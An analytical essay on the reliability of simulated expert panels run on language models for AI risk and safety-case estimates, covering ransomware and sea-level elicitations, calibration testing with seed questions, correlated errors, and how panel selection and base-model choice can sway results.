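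The human experts all took the larger figure, but in each model panel four of the five personas took the smaller one. When the researchers rewrote the question to ask about victims who pay, every first-round estimate for the easiest task came within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's estimates then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

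Discussion made the misunderstanding worse in the Opus panel. One persona, a defensive security specialist, had read the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. The mediator then reported an average of $254,000 and mentioned one notably higher estimate. The specialist called itself an outlier and lowered its answer to $275,000. The same persona in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and suggested that the others were confusing the size of a ransom with the chance of receiving one. A human facilitator who saw answers of $175,000 and $575,000 would probably have asked what each expert was estimating, as the IDEA protocol intends.

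The problem did not show in the Opus panel's written explanations, which referred only to slightly better targeting and modest increases. The researchers found the calculation of $165,000 in the models' reasoning traces, the longer working a model produces before its answer. Anyone who wants to audit a model panel therefore needs to keep those traces.

The same ambiguity might explain part of SaferAI's result. The smaller starting point is 70% below the larger one, and 70% is also the biggest gap Murray and colleagues report between their simulated experts and the humans. They do not say which quantity produced that gap, so the match could be a coincidence. Checking the simulated experts' reasoning on the ransom question would show whether it is.

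### Sea-level rise

The third study was about sea-level rise. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published the estimates of 22 experts on how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea levels by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The experts gave estimates for a lower and a higher path of warming, in the format of Cooke's classical model. Lorenz and Fritz compared their model panels with the 14 usable sets of answers.

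For 2050 under high warming, the human median was about 120 mm and both models' medians were about 65 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, but Opus 4.1's no longer fell short of it, and the two models differed by a factor of 2.6. The study came out before the models' training data ended, so that data may have included its results, but the models did not simply repeat them.

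The human median is also only an estimate, but the 2050 sea level will eventually be known, unlike the number of ransomware groups in a hypothetical world. For now, the result shows that two models from different companies can agree closely with each other and differ from human specialists by a factor of almost two. *Scalable Delphi* had treated the models' similar predictions of benchmark scores as a sign that the estimates reflected the task rather than one model's peculiarities. Agreement is weak evidence of that when the models have learned from much the same texts. On the ransom question, each model also made the same choice under four of five personas, and the exception was the same persona for both models.

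Lorenz and Fritz also used the ice sheets to show how a panel could update an old assessment. They gave GPT-5.1 measurements made after 2018, which showed the ice sheets adding almost exactly as much to sea level as the earlier trend implied. Its medians fell by between 11% and 28%. The estimate for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. A human panel would have had to meet again, and its members would have remembered their old answers. A decrease is sensible, but it is less clear that a few years of measurements should lower a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about how large the change should have been.

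### Personas and base models

An organiser could make a panel more varied by writing more personas or by using more than one base model, the language model that plays them. In the ransomware study, changing the base model made more difference. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points. After mediation, the gap between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

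The personas made little difference in the malware study either. Telling a model that it has worked in security for ten years does not give it the knowledge a person would gain from that work. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, the panel's estimates moved by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1.

A panel of five personas on one model is therefore close to a single opinion repeated five times, and adding a second model increases variety more than adding a sixth persona. This also makes it hard to generalize about language models. SaferAI found its simulated experts, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, too cautious, yet Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans on malware and far higher ones on the number of ransomware attacks. Both models came from the same company, so we can't predict how cautious a model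 will be from its developer. SaferAI also used different prompts and no second round, either of which could have contributed to the difference.

Some of the contrast depends on how the studies summarise the human answers. The human experts' mean estimate for the number of criminal groups at the highest level was 52 in the first round, while their final median was 30. The mean was higher because a few experts gave much larger figures than the rest. GPT-5.1's estimate of 27 is 48% below the mean but only 10% below the median. SaferAI compared increases in average damage, which a few pessimistic experts can dominate, while Lorenz and Fritz compared medians for this study. A model that answers like a typical expert can therefore fall well below the human figure on SaferAI's measure but close to it on Lorenz and Fritz's.

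The dependence on the base model is a problem for a safety case whichever model is right. A developer who wanted a low estimate of cyber risk could choose GPT-5.1 over Opus 4.1 and cut the calculated number of attacks by a factor of almost 19 while following the same published procedure. Reviewers could prevent this by naming the models in advance or by requiring results from several. These could include models with open weights, which anyone can keep and run unchanged years later. The open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about as well on the benchmark test as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the open models came out after all three benchmarks and may have learned some of the answers.

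### Narrow ranges

The estimates from a model panel tend to be too similar to each other. Those of SaferAI's simulated experts varied less than those of the nine human experts. The simulated experts were also less consistent about giving wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The humans' distribution of total damage had a longer tail of extreme outcomes as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which makes sense because nobody has yet observed such abilities. The simulated experts' distribution did not show this pattern.

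Mediation narrows the spread further. In *Scalable Delphi*, a measure of disagreement within each ransomware panel fell between rounds from 0.73 to 0.55 for the humans, from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1, and from 0.10 to 0.08 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's disagreement had little room to fall because it started at about a seventh of the humans'. Some of the narrowing in the Opus panel came from the specialist abandoning the correct reading of the ransom question.

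Comparisons with known answers confirm that the panels' ranges are too narrow. When the panels estimated the hidden benchmark scores, their ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases. According to the February version of the paper, a reliable method must give accurate estimates, and its ranges must contain the true value about as often as stated. The panels met only the first requirement. In the revised version, Lorenz and Fritz accept that the spread only partly tracks uncertainty. They recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models instead of the final spread.

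The width of a panel's range can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a developer has to show that there is at most a 5% chance of more than $1 billion of extra damage in a year, and two panels both give a median of $300 million. The first panel's 90% range is $100 million to $900 million, and the second's is $30 million to $3 billion. If the uncertainty is log-normal, the chance of exceeding $1 billion is about 4% for the first panel and 19% for the second, so the system passes with the first and fails with the second.

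An analyst could widen a model panel's ranges until they contain 90% of the known benchmark scores, which would correct the panel's overconfidence on benchmarks. Its ranges for the number of criminal groups might need to be widened by a much larger factor, which the analyst can't work out from the benchmarks.

### Whether benchmark predictions say anything about attacks

In the benchmark test, the panel estimates a missing score in a table. One instance estimated that GPT-4o would score about 30% on Cybench, reasoning that it was weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 60%, and clearly stronger than o3-mini, which scored 22.5%. This takes some knowledge of AI models and a little arithmetic. Lorenz and Fritz found that the descriptions of the agents produced most of the improvement on Cybench, and the description of the benchmark produced less. The test therefore mainly shows that the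 panel can rank AI models by ability.

Estimating how many criminal groups would form if they had a powerful AI model requires other knowledge, such as why people join such groups, what the police do, and whether victims still pay. There are no neighbouring values to interpolate between. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a risk model that separates an attacker's capability from their willingness to attack and from the resulting damage. A hacking benchmark gives evidence only about capability. GovAI adds that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm.

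GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 did almost equally well on the benchmark test, with Brier scores of 0.129 and 0.128, but their estimates of the number of criminal groups differed by a factor of 6.5. At least one of those estimates must be badly wrong, and the test scores don't indicate which.

Lorenz and Fritz describe the test as a necessary condition, so failing it would disqualify a panel, but passing it would not prove the panel reliable. For example, suppose a regulator initially gives a 50% chance that a panel is good at estimating real attacks. A good panel would pass the test 95% of the time, and a bad one would pass 80% of the time because it could still know a lot about AI models. By Bayes' theorem, a pass would raise the regulator's confidence only to 54%, while a failure would lower it to 20%.

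Agreement with human experts is also limited evidence that a model panel is accurate, because the experts can be wrong. For the biology trial, the median forecast that Parry and colleagues collected was five times the actual success rate of novices with AI models, and a model panel that matched it would have made the same error.

Some critics think that even human experts shouldn't start from the benchmark. In a comment on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one reader guessed that cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if SaferAI described everything a new AI model could do and asked them directly about the yearly risk. A model panel could answer both the benchmark-based and the direct questions in an afternoon. A large difference between the answers would show that the way of asking mattered, but deciding which answer was better would still require a known outcome.

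### Panels of people and models together

*Scalable Delphi* cites a study by Roland Mueller and colleagues (2024) of a hybrid Delphi panel, in which people and a model rated scenarios of the future. The model's ratings correlated moderately with people's and were more positive. If a model panel's ratings lean in one direction, adding them to a human panel's shifts the average the same way, so the organisers have to decide how much weight to give them.

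In the first round of ransomware estimates, the nine human experts' mean estimate for the number of criminal groups at the highest level was 52. The mean was 27 for the five GPT-5.1 personas and 176 for the five Opus 4.1 personas. The table shows how a mixed panel's mean changes depending on whether each persona counts as one expert or a model's five personas together count as one.

| Model added to the nine humans | Each persona counts as one expert | All five personas count as one |
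|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43 | 50 |
| Opus 4.1 | 96 | 64 |

When each persona counts as an expert, the choice of model more than doubles the answer. Counting the five personas as one panel member greatly reduces the difference, and describes them more accurately because they differ so little after mediation. Even then, Opus 4.1 moves the average by 12 groups, more than the baseline of 10.

Having the human experts give their estimates before they see the model's figures avoids anchoring and lets the organisers measure how far the figures change those estimates. Showing the figures to only a randomly chosen half of the experts would separate the effect of the figures from the effect of ordinary discussion.

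A model panel could be most useful for testing a questionnaire before experts answer it, which does not require the model's estimates to be accurate. The reasoning traces of all the GPT-5.1 personas mentioned that the ransom worksheet was inconsistent. SaferAI had to discard the answers of two of the seven remaining experts in its malware pilot because they had misread the questions. For about $11, an organiser could give a questionnaire to a model panel, read the reasoning traces, and rewrite any question that the personas interpret differently.

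## How far a panel's calibration can be tested

Experts can all read a question the same way and still answer it wrongly. An organiser can test how good their answers are by scoring the same experts on seed questions, as researchers have done for decades in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanology and public health.

### Experts' record on seed questions

The largest record of calibration tests comes from Cooke's classical model, which weights experts by their calibration and by how narrow their ranges are. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions from the experts' own fields. About three-quarters of the experts failed a calibration test that a well-calibrated expert should fail only one time in twenty. *Expert Elicitation*, a 2018 article on 33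 of those studies, reported that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

The test depends on where the true answers fall in an expert's distributions, so these figures do not show how often the ranges contained the truth. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten quantities. If the ranges contain six of the true answers, with hits and misses spread evenly above and below her medians, she scores about 0.10 and passes at the 5% level. If they contain five, she scores about 0.01 and fails. But she would also fail with nine answers inside her ranges if all ten were above her medians, because her medians would be consistently too low.

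The test may fail some well-calibrated experts because it treats seed questions as independent, although organisers often ask about the same indicator in several regions or years. An unexpected fall in oil prices, for example, can make an expert miss five questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated calibrated experts answering related questions, and the standard test rejected up to 68% of them. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

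A simple correction multiplies the test statistic by the effective number of questions divided by the actual number. If an expert's statistic over 20 questions is 10, her usual score is 0.02 and she fails. If the 20 questions are equivalent to only 12 independent ones, the statistic becomes 10 × 12/20 = 6, her score rises to 0.11, and she passes.

Panels did much better than their members. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and the equal-weighted average of the experts' distributions failed the test in only one. This average is wide when experts disagree, which makes up for the narrowness of their individual ranges. Averaging the limits of the ranges, as Hemming and colleagues do in their guide to the IDEA protocol, does not widen the result in this way, and it failed in 18 of the 33 studies. SaferAI's simulation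 draws each run from one randomly chosen expert, which amounts to averaging the distributions.

Single-figure estimates also depend on whether the experts' medians are averaged, or their distributions are averaged first and the median taken afterwards. Cooke and colleagues describe a question about how many of 11,277 ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella, to which the answer was 200. The mean of 48 experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Across 570 predictions, the error from the first method was typically 1.46 times the error from the second. Cooke and colleagues call this a 46% reduction in error, but a ratio of 1.46 is a reduction of about 32%.

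### Performance weights on new questions

Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts' performance carries over from one question to another by randomly reassigning the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the scrambled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

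They also set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the better combined score, which is calibration multiplied by information, in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since performance weights had a lower average calibration score (0.43) than equal weights (0.54). Perfect calibration would average 0.5. But a study with ten seed questions leaves only two for testing, and an expert whose 90% ranges miss one of two answers can still score about 0.19. The low number of failures among equal-weighted panels is better evidence of calibration, because that count is based on all the seed questions and equal weights don't depend on the answers.

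Other researchers held back one question at a time and got weaker results. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could explain, and Lin and Cheng found no significant difference in 40. Colson and Cooke object that holding back one question at a time is biased. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst holds back a tail, the remaining tosses make the first expert four times as credible as the second, and the panel gives the missing toss a 68% chance of being heads. Holding back a head causes the opposite error. The objection is sound, but Cooke developed the classical model and co-wrote both papers that favour it, so independent replication would be valuable.

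The weights in a single study can also be unstable. One of the 49 studies was the ice-sheet elicitation that *Scalable Delphi* repeated with language models. Cooke and colleagues' analysis of it covered 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Seven of the experts had anywhere from no weight to all of it, depending on which 13 questions were used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests support the weighting method but don't validate any one set of weights.

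Performance weights can also combine different language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The panel's accuracy rose from 85.85% with five seed questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. A safety case, unlike an exam, doesn't supply plenty of seed questions that closely resemble the real ones.

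All these tests use experts' scores on some seed questions to predict their scores on others. Colson and Cooke point out that researchers rarely learn the true values of the quantities they asked experts to estimate. A good score on questions about past ransomware attacks is therefore only indirect evidence that an expert can judge attacks that use future AI models.

### Forecasts of AI progress

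Some forecasts about AI can now be checked against outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted a score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% on one problem set, though scores may differ on others. Most of the institute's panel on biological risk also expected AI to take longer than it did to match a top team of virologists.

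Although experts underestimate AI progress, forecasts of what people would achieve with AI have been too high. Far fewer laboratory novices completed the core tasks than forecasters expected. There is therefore no simple correction for estimates of harm, such as raising them all.

The two kinds of error can cancel out. Suppose a panel gives a dangerous capability a 20% chance of arriving this year, and gives a catastrophe a 1% chance if the capability arrives. Ignoring other causes, the panel's overall estimate of catastrophe is 0.2%. If the capability is certain to arrive but the chance of catastrophe is then only 0.2%, the overall estimate is right even though each part is wrong by a factor of five. Once the capability arrived, the panel would put the risk at 1%, which is five times too high.

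Benchmark forecasts also give little evidence of how well an expert estimates many of the factors in a risk model. An expert who underestimates programming scores has no obvious reason to misjudge how often ransomware victims pay. But if AI advances faster than she expected, her forecasts of several benchmarks will probably all be too low.

Correlation between questions makes benchmark scores less useful as seed questions than their number suggests. In Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least *ρ*, any number of questions in Cooke's usual format is worth at most about 3.7/*ρ* independent ones. With a minimum correlation of 0.5, a hundred questions about next year's benchmark scores would be worth fewer than eight independent questions.

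### Language models as forecasters

*AI forecasting in 2026* and the Metaculus tournament both ranked the best human forecasters above automated ones. The ForecastBench benchmark also tracks how AI systems' forecasts compare with people's, but Jackson and colleagues note that such benchmarks have not yet targeted the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

Some of the models' forecasting skill comes from looking things up. *Scalable Delphi* cites a study in which models approached the accuracy of human crowds by retrieving information. Retrieval can help a model forecast whether a court will rule by June, but a model can't look up the number of ransomware groups in a world where every criminal has a powerful AI model, because nobody has observed that world.

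*Scalable Delphi* distinguishes predicting whether an event will happen from estimating a rate under stated assumptions, which is what a risk model needs. An example is the share of attacks that would succeed against a company with certain defences. One successful attack would not show whether that share is 30% or 60%, and a different assumption about the defences would change the share.

A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. If each condition has a 5% chance, only about 50 of a thousand forecasts can be scored, and those 50 may be unrepresentative. For example, companies with poor safety practices probably have more emergencies, so a record of real emergencies would overrepresent their shutdown decisions. A panel that was right about companies in general might then look overconfident.

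Skill on frequent events does not guarantee skill on rare ones, because the Brier score barely penalizes errors at very small probabilities. Forecasting 1% when the true probability is 3% worsens the expected score by only 0.0004, so a language model could rank well in a tournament even if it were wrong by a factor of three about every rare event.

### How many claims a test needs

A developer that wants 95% confidence in an argument with seven components needs about 99.3% confidence in each. Someone could test a panel's calibration at that level by collecting claims it rated at 99.3% and counting how many turn out to be false.

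If such claims fail 0.7% of the time, the chance that *n* independent claims all hold is 0.993ⁿ. This falls just below 5% when *n* is 427. So 427 claims without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than 0.7%. If one claim fails, the test needs 676 claims. The table gives the numbers for other levels of confidence.

| Panel's confidence in each claim | Claims needed if none fails | Claims needed if one fails |
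|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.3% | 427 | 676 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

This test is hard even for a good panel. A panel whose claims fail exactly 0.7% of the time, as stated, has only a 5% chance of getting through 427 claims without a failure. An overcautious panel, with a true failure rate of 0.1%, would still pass only about 65% of the time.

Detecting a badly overconfident panel is much easier than confirming that a panel is well calibrated. If claims rated 99.3% likely to be true fail 0.7% of the time, as they should, two or more out of 50 would fail less than 5% of the time. If the claims fail 10% of the time, two or more would fail about 97% of the time. Fifty resolved claims can therefore expose a panel that understates the failure rate by a factor of 14, but they can't show that a panel is right.

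The 427 claims would also have to be independent, but claims from the same safety case are not, because they concern the same company and AI system and often rely on the same tests. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims in each case and *r* is the correlation between their failures. With 50 claims per case and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 5.9. As a rough guide, the test would need about 2,500 claims from 50 safety cases, all with known outcomes.

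### What shared error does to a panel

A larger panel doesn't reduce the number of claims the test needs. It may not improve the estimates much either. If members' errors are equally large and have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* members is as accurate as the average of

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent members. The table shows this effective number.

| Panel members | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
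|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a panel of 50 is equivalent to fewer than two independent members, and adding more can't raise that number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The 50-member GPT-4o-mini panel's estimates varied between runs as much as the average of at most two to six independent members would, depending on the question, which implies a correlation of at least 0.15 to 0.5. This estimate excludes errors that GPT-4o-mini repeats in every run, which would raise the correlation further.

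An analyst can't tell from the members' answers alone how large their shared error is. Suppose she assumes that 50 members are independent when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. From the spread of their answers, she would expect the panel's average to have a typical error of about 0.09 times one member's. The real figure is 0.78, almost nine times as large. To estimate the correlation, she would need seed questions, so that she could check whether members erred in the same direction on the same questions.

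Independent experts can also make errors too extreme for averaging to remove. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' point forecasts appear to have very fat tails, so huge errors are relatively common. The average of such forecasts may not converge as the number of experts grows. In the extreme case of a Cauchy distribution, the average of 50 independent errors is as widely spread as a single error. The median is much more stable, but it doesn't correct errors that all the members share.

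### Who chooses the panel, the briefing and the prompts

Whoever organises a panel can change its answer by choosing which experts to recruit, even if all of them are well qualified and sincere. If a developer recruited only from the respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey whose risk estimates were in the lower half, the panel's median outbreak risk would be about 0.005% a year instead of 0.3%. Recruiting only from the upper half would give about 1%.

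A developer could choose panellists who are sceptical of AI risk without asking candidates for their estimates. Many experts have published their views, and the developer could also favour a profession or research group whose members tend to be sceptical. Even an organiser with no stake in the result will tend to recruit people it knows.

The organiser also has influence through the briefing, which determines which test results the experts see and which baseline they start from. Experts can't account for a failed test that the developer left out. Jackson and colleagues report concerns at their workshop about under-reporting, gaming of benchmarks and the lack of standard templates for reporting results.

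With a model panel, the organiser also writes the prompts and chooses the base model. Either choice can change the answer greatly, as the ransomware estimates in *Scalable Delphi* showed.

A developer that used its own model to assess its own products would have a further conflict of interest. Because it trains the model, it could lower the model's risk estimates, either deliberately or as a side effect of training it to describe the company's products favourably. Any bias could raise or lower the estimates, depending on the question. A model that overrated the company's AI systems would give higher estimates of what criminals could do with them, while one that overrated the company's safeguards would give lower estimates of how often criminals get access.

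Jackson and colleagues call the underlying problem "epistemic circularity". A mild form of it has already occurred when SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate experts and also placed that model on the scale of AI ability the experts were considering. The prompts described a hypothetical AI model by the hardest task it could solve, so a product name couldn't bias the estimates. But if Claude had failed to identify a way to use AI in an attack, its estimates would still have left it out, even though criminals might think of it.

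The benchmark test in *Scalable Delphi* could be used to look for favouritism. An analyst could compare the errors of the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels on agents that use OpenAI models, then on agents that use Anthropic models. If each panel overrated its own developer's agents relative to the other panel, that would be evidence of bias. The comparison would not cover judgements about safeguards or the developer's executives, which are more likely to determine whether a system passes.

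### Seed questions from safety work

Safety work could supply better seed questions than general forecasting does. A panel could predict the results of an uplift trial before anyone sees them, or how long a company will take to suspend an AI agent in a surprise drill. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of partial validation, in which researchers test one component of a risk model when they cannot test the whole.

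Defeaters, or doubts about a safety case, also provide data for testing calibration, because every completed investigation gives an outcome to compare with the panel's probability. Suppose a panel gives each of a set of doubts a probability of 67%, but the true rate is 50%. About 65 independent investigations would have an 80% chance of revealing the difference at the 5% significance level. Several developers could reach that number by pooling their records.

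Such a record would help developers decide which doubts to investigate first, a task in which a panel mostly gives moderate probabilities. It would not validate a rating of 99.3%. Developers may also investigate the most likely doubts first, so the record would include few unlikely ones, such as scheming, to which GPT-4o-mini gave 19%. If the developer decides whether its own investigation has confirmed a doubt, it controls the answers to the seed questions.

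### Outside selection and several base models

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought an organisation that helps a developer with a risk model should not later audit it. Some wanted the developer to produce a first version and external evaluators to challenge it using independent information. Jackson and colleagues also suggest studying random assignment of evaluators, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. An outside body could likewise draw panel members at random from a list of qualified people, and fix the questions and base models before anyone gives an estimate.

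An outside body may have few experts to choose from. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware study, and nine took part. In a small field, many of the best-informed people work for AI developers or depend on them for funding or access. Even if an outside body chooses the panel, the developer still controls much of the evidence unless that body can run its own tests.

Using several base models makes it harder to pick a convenient answer and reduces shared error, but the benefit is limited. Suppose the errors of two personas have a correlation of 0.9 on the same base model and 0.5 on different ones. Ten personas on one model are then equivalent to 1.1 independent experts. Five personas on each of two models are equivalent to 1.4, and adding more models can't raise the figure above 2. The correlation between models from different companies may be higher than 0.5 because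 they learn from many of the same texts, and nobody can measure it for questions without known answers.

### Publishing individual estimates

If organisers publish every member's estimates and reasons, outsiders can recalculate the result with a different averaging rule, leave out the highest or lowest answer, or check whether a few people determined the outcome. They can also score the panel years later if any questions resolve. *Scalable Delphi* could repeat three human studies only because their individual estimates were available, and it describes such studies as scarce.

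Publishing detailed estimates of which attack steps AI makes easier could help attackers, so Jackson and colleagues discuss tiered disclosure, in which trusted technical bodies see more than the public does. Experts who work in the industry may also be less frank if colleagues can identify them, though codenames reduce that problem. A published record includes only the panels that someone chose to publish, so a developer could run three panels and release the most reassuring one, unless it had to register each panel before the first round.
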